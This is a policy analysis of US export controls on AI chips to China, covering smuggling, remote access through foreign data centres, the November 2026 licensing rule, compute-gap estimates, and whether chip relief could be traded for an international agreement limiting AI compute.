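Until November 2026, it was generally legal for Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP, as quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

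Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that Congress was investigating, shows how hard it can be to tell remote access from diversion. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Grunewald reports that Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of the chips but could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if no chips were diverted, Chinese companies could still use a very large number of them remotely.

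Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI compute from data centres abroad (Kok, Yew and Ng 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). This fits the other estimates fairly well. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, on top of the 660,000 it had smuggled. If rented chips were 30% of the total, there were about 800,000 of them, and the total was about 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggled and rented chips would then be about half of China's compute, which is close to Grunewald's own estimate of "almost half".

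*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese firms rented chips abroad. BIS announced a new rule on 16 November, days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres outside the United States now need a US licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Exporters also need one to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore or Brazil. BIS said these countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion" (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

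The restriction on data centres closes a legal route, and the country licences let BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips. A licence for five other countries would do little to stop these re-exports unless the chips passed through one of those countries.

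Amodei had worried less about remote access than about chips inside China because Washington could cut off remote access instantly. The first reactions to the rule support this view. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said that the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Kok and colleagues also report that bankers stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose. Before the announcement, IFP had expected Chinese companies' overseas supply to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, so much of the rule's effect may be to prevent future growth.

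### The compute gap and Huawei's output

The United States has far more computing power than China, despite smuggling and remote access. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Those figures go by where the chips are, so China's share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, counts those chips and projects that the United States will have about six times the compute available to Chinese firms in 2027. It projects twelve times as much if Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

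The controls therefore pass the compute test, because China has not closed the gap. But leaks and licensed sales may be reducing the US advantage to about half of what it could be. Some of the gap also comes from the Chinese government's own decisions. In November Reuters reported that it was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would have added about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute.

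China can't yet replace the missing chips with its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the figure at 4% even if Huawei makes two million chips this year, and expects it to fall to 2% in 2027. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

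The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory. So the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment seem to be working better than those on finished chips. Even if Huawei wins most of the Chinese market, as Huang fears, China could still be short of compute because that market would be small.

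Huawei's chips are more useful for running models than for training them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, notes that open-source software can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. It quotes a Chinese analyst who says Huawei and its rival Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks for which companies wanted Nvidia's H200. If so, Chinese companies could keep their scarce Nvidia chips for training, which would ease the shortage but not end it.

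### Distillation and the capability gap

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is much narrower than the gap in compute. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report of 27 November, describes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals. Some of this progress may depend on chips that American companies own, so it does not show that chips matter little.

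The reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model had to learn from its own attempts, many of them wrong. A developer with access to a stronger model can instead train on that model's worked solutions, relying on trial and error that the stronger model's developer has already done. Washington has accused Chinese labs of training their models to imitate American ones, though outsiders can't easily tell how much any particular model gained from this.

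Suppose two Chinese companies release equally good models, one trained with 5,000 chips and no outside help, and the other with 1,000 chips and a million answers from an American model. Their test scores would not show which company used more chips. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, can only copy a model that already exists, and the developer still needs chips to train the new model and serve its users.

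Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. If the gap widens, it won't be obvious which of the two was responsible, so the effect of the November rule will be hard to measure.

A chip shortage may be easier to see in how many models a country can train and how many people can use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China could always find enough compute for a few important projects, but that its limited total would restrict how many leading companies it could have, how many models they could train at once and how widely they could offer them. There are signs of this in late 2026. An analyst at Maybank told the *Straits Times* that China's top chipmaker, SMIC, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek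 faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. He expected start-ups like Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent compute from their larger rivals.

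## Whether the controls can buy an agreement on AI compute

If Chinese companies are waiting more than a year for chips, Washington can use chips to bargain with Beijing. Some people want it to offer chips in exchange for an international agreement limiting the compute used for the most advanced AI. According to the public record, Washington has so far traded chips for minerals and money, but not for any promise about AI.

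### What China would be agreeing to

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI did so because, according to its *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. Verification is a key part of the draft because the two countries don't trust each other.

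Some countries would probably stay out of the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement could still work if member countries controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Offering China chips in return for a limit on compute is slightly odd, since every chip sold makes the limit easier to break. So Washington could hardly promise unrestricted sales, but it could offer chips for running existing models, in data centres open to inspectors. China would probably value these chips, though less than ones it could use as it liked.

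### Leverage and trust

Supporters of using the controls this way argue that China will accept a mutual pause in AI development only if the alternative is a race it is losing. If the United States let China catch up in compute first, they say, China would be well placed to race and would have little reason to stop. They argue that chip relief should be part of the deal, just as countries give up weapons as part of an arms control treaty and not before it. They add that the controls have already damaged relations with China, and that lifting them now would give up the US advantage without restoring trust.

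Critics reply that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that trust is scarcer. They argue that the United States has many other ways to put pressure on China, but that the Chinese government does not believe American promises. Measures that Beijing considers hostile make it less likely to believe them. The critics also think lifting the controls would restore some trust, but leave less than if Washington had never imposed them. Relations have improved after worse hostility, since American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States was granting China permanent normal trade relations.

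The critics also argue that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed the controls to get a pause. BIS gave military reasons for the controls in 2022, which supports this claim. The best-known defenders of the controls don't propose to trade them away either. Amodei, for example, wants to keep a US lead and opposes selling China any powerful chips. A government that took his advice would have leverage but no plan to use it for a deal.

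One proposal is to tie the controls openly to China's refusal of an agreement, much as Western governments tied sanctions on Russia to its invasion of Ukraine. Washington would propose a framework first and restrict chips only if China rejected it, so Beijing would know how to get the restrictions lifted. The controls are already in place, so it is too late to follow that order, but Washington could still announce the terms on which it would ease them. Supporters of the controls oppose easing them unilaterally because they think an agreement probably would not follow, which would leave the United States weaker. Announcing terms would largely avoid this problem, since the United States would give up nothing until China accepted.

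There is also an objection to bargaining with export controls at all. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments used to change them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed. Now that Washington has traded them for economic concessions, allies have reason to doubt that the controls are about security, and to fear being left exposed if Washington reverses course. This is a good argument against trading chips for minerals, but a weaker one against a compute agreement, because a China that accepted verified limits on its AI would have changed its behaviour, which is one of the traditional reasons for easing controls.

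A harder problem is that effective controls might make China more willing to sign an agreement but the United States less willing. China is unlikely to sign an agreement that leaves it permanently behind, so any limit would probably have to be the same for both countries. The better the controls work, the larger the lead the United States would give up by accepting an equal limit. Some critics suspect that this is why Washington and Moscow agreed on nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

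### An example with numbers

A party's no-deal outcome is what it can expect if negotiations fail. The better that outcome is, the less the party will concede. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for China, in arbitrary units. They are invented and are only meant to illustrate how leaks and distrust affect the bargain.

| | Controls hold | Chips leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50 | 50 |
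| Chip relief | 20 | 10 |
| No deal | 40 | 60 |
| Gain from agreeing | 30 | 0 |
| Gain if relief has even odds | 20 | −5 |

If the controls hold, an agreement with chip relief is worth 70 to China and no deal is worth 40, so China gains 30 by signing. If smuggled and rented chips get through, China does better in the race and no deal is worth 60. Relief is then worth only 10, because China already has many of the chips it would receive. An agreement with relief is also worth 60, so China gains nothing by signing.

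Now suppose China thinks there is only an even chance that Washington will deliver the relief, which halves the relief's expected value. China still gains 20 by signing if the controls hold. If chips leak, signing loses it 5, so it refuses.

The table assumes that the United States would respect the limit on its own AI. Suppose China sees only an even chance of this, and that a broken agreement is worth 10 to China, because it would have stopped while the United States carried on and kept the chips. Even if the controls hold, signing is then worth half of 70 plus half of 10, which is 40, the same as no deal, so distrust removes the whole gain, as the leaks did. If the controls cause much of China's distrust, they could prevent the deal that their supporters hope to get from them.

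Leaks also make an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors can't check a limit on compute without knowing roughly how many chips a country has. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end. The number of chips DeepSeek probably used to train V4-Pro is about 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. China could therefore declare every chip it had bought legally, hide about 1% of the smuggled ones, and train a model of that size in secret.

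Cloud computing might make compute easier to count. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests stopping all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with some monitoring for dangerous work. The data centres' owners would then know how much compute each customer used. But Washington could cut off that access, which Amodei saw as an advantage but which makes the offer worth less to Beijing. The November 2026 rule reduced this kind of access, although BIS could in principle attach conditions to the licences it now requires.

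### What chip relief has bought

Nvidia's H20 was the first AI chip to become part of a bargain. On the same day in April 2025, the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% and told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. China had recently restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. In May it stopped rare earth exports entirely, according to CSIS, and the United States responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June, China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of the H20.

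American officials contradicted each other about whether the reversal was part of a trade for rare earths. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written soon afterwards, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested there had been one. Officials also began to claim that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along, which they had not said when they imposed it. On either account, China made no promise about AI.

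It is unclear whether Washington or Beijing had more leverage. Rhodium Group interprets the reversal partly as an admission that China's pressure had worked. Besides rare earths, Beijing can use its competition law as leverage, because large foreign mergers often need its approval. The day before the H20 decision, its regulator conditionally approved the purchase of Ansys, an engineering software firm, by the American chip-design company Synopsys. Rhodium Group suspects that the approval was in return for American restraint on design software. These tools make failing to reach a deal worse for the United States, and nothing would stop China from using them in talks about compute.

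Much the same thing happened in the autumn of 2025. Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and two weeks later China announced a much wider system of rare earth controls that also applied to other countries' exports. Washington then suspended its new measures for a year in exchange for China doing the same. CSIS found that Washington had in effect stopped taking any export control action that might affect China.

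In December 2025, Trump relaxed the controls again, this time for a stronger chip. He allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China on the condition that the US government receive a 25% cut of the sales. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes this cut as a tariff. Nobody has reported that China promised anything in return. If the H200 was valuable to Beijing, Washington gave up a concession it might have used in a negotiation.

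Beijing has not acted as though it values the H200 highly. In November 2026 it was still holding up shipments from Hong Kong, and Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought this was because China was trying to build its own chips. An earlier sign was that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred Chinese data centres from installing the H20, according to Rhodium Group, though officials may not have enforced them.

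Chinese companies, by contrast, badly want Nvidia's chips, as the smuggling shows. The Chinese government may be turning down H200s to protect Huawei and avoid depending on Washington. In that case, easing the controls is worth little to the officials who would have to sign an agreement, however much DeepSeek or Alibaba would like it. Or the government may be holding out for Blackwell chips, in which case Washington still has something to offer. Beijing's angry reaction to the November rule on remote access suggests that it cares about losing compute, although it might have objected just as strongly on principle.

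China made some small commitments on AI in 2026, but not in exchange for chips. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. China's official account of the September meeting, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, but does not mention chips. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the meeting, and that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement.

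Chips may still have played some part, because the truce had involved American restraint on export controls. The first AI dialogue also took place within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), so the two governments could discuss chips and AI limits together in those talks, though neither has said that it linked the two issues.

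On 16 November the United States announced its new chip rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, so Washington had given no chip relief in return.

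The new rule seems unlikely to have frightened Beijing into agreeing, because the commitments required very little of China and Xi was already calling for cooperation on AI safety. The meeting is better evidence that chip controls do not make all cooperation on AI impossible. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* had argued that the two can coexist, while admitting that the controls cause antagonism. But agreeing to talk, or to keep a human involved in launching an attack, requires much less trust than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

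None of these episodes shows whether the US could trade chips for a limit on compute, because there is no sign that Washington has asked for one. Before the September meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In Shenzhen he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology. He is due to meet Xi again in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Chips could come up on either occasion, but the recent pattern suggests Washington is more likely to trade them for concessions on tariffs, farm goods and rare earths than for a limit on compute.

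### How long the leverage could last

Chatham House doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint for AI. It gives three reasons: smuggling is hard to stop when demand is so high, developers can improve models without more computing power, and countries benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from having the best model. The first reason has become more convincing since the article was published in April 2026. The second relies partly on DeepSeek, which Chatham House says succeeded through clever engineering rather than the most advanced chips. The evidence that DeepSeek then used Blackwell chips for V4 weakens that example. The alternative Chatham House proposes also includes limits on training compute and checks on cloud customers, which would be of little use if chips did not matter.

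Cold War export controls offer a longer record. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated them against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what that experience implies for China, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work. He thought controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The list of controlled goods also kept growing, which made the controls harder to enforce. In 1987 American analysts noticed unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators found that a Japanese company and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach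 of the rules.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that was bad at using the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are good at this, so China should be harder to hold back. But the Soviet Union could get many controlled goods from several countries, while only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips and the memory they need. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests the memory bottleneck could last through 2028. CoCom's history gives good reason to expect the chip controls to weaken, but it isn't much help in predicting how quickly.

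How Washington relaxes the controls also matters. Rhodium Group describes a "sliding scale", under which the United States allows sales of better chips as Huawei's improve, so that Nvidia can keep competing in China. This gives Beijing an extra reason to support Huawei, since every improvement in Chinese chips also brings access to better American ones. China would get relief by investing in its own industry, without having to offer anything on AI. Rhodium Group expected the controls on chipmaking equipment to stay in place under such a policy. Those controls may now be more useful in bargaining than the controls on chips, because they limit what China can make for itself, but for the same reason Washington would be most reluctant to give them up.

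If China expects the controls to weaken, it can improve its no-deal outcome by waiting. Waiting makes sense if AI develops over decades, but it is much riskier if Amodei is right that the decisive period will come by 2030, because China might still be short of chips then. The leverage from the controls therefore depends partly on how soon Xi expects very powerful AI, and an American estimate of the date would help the US only if he believed it.
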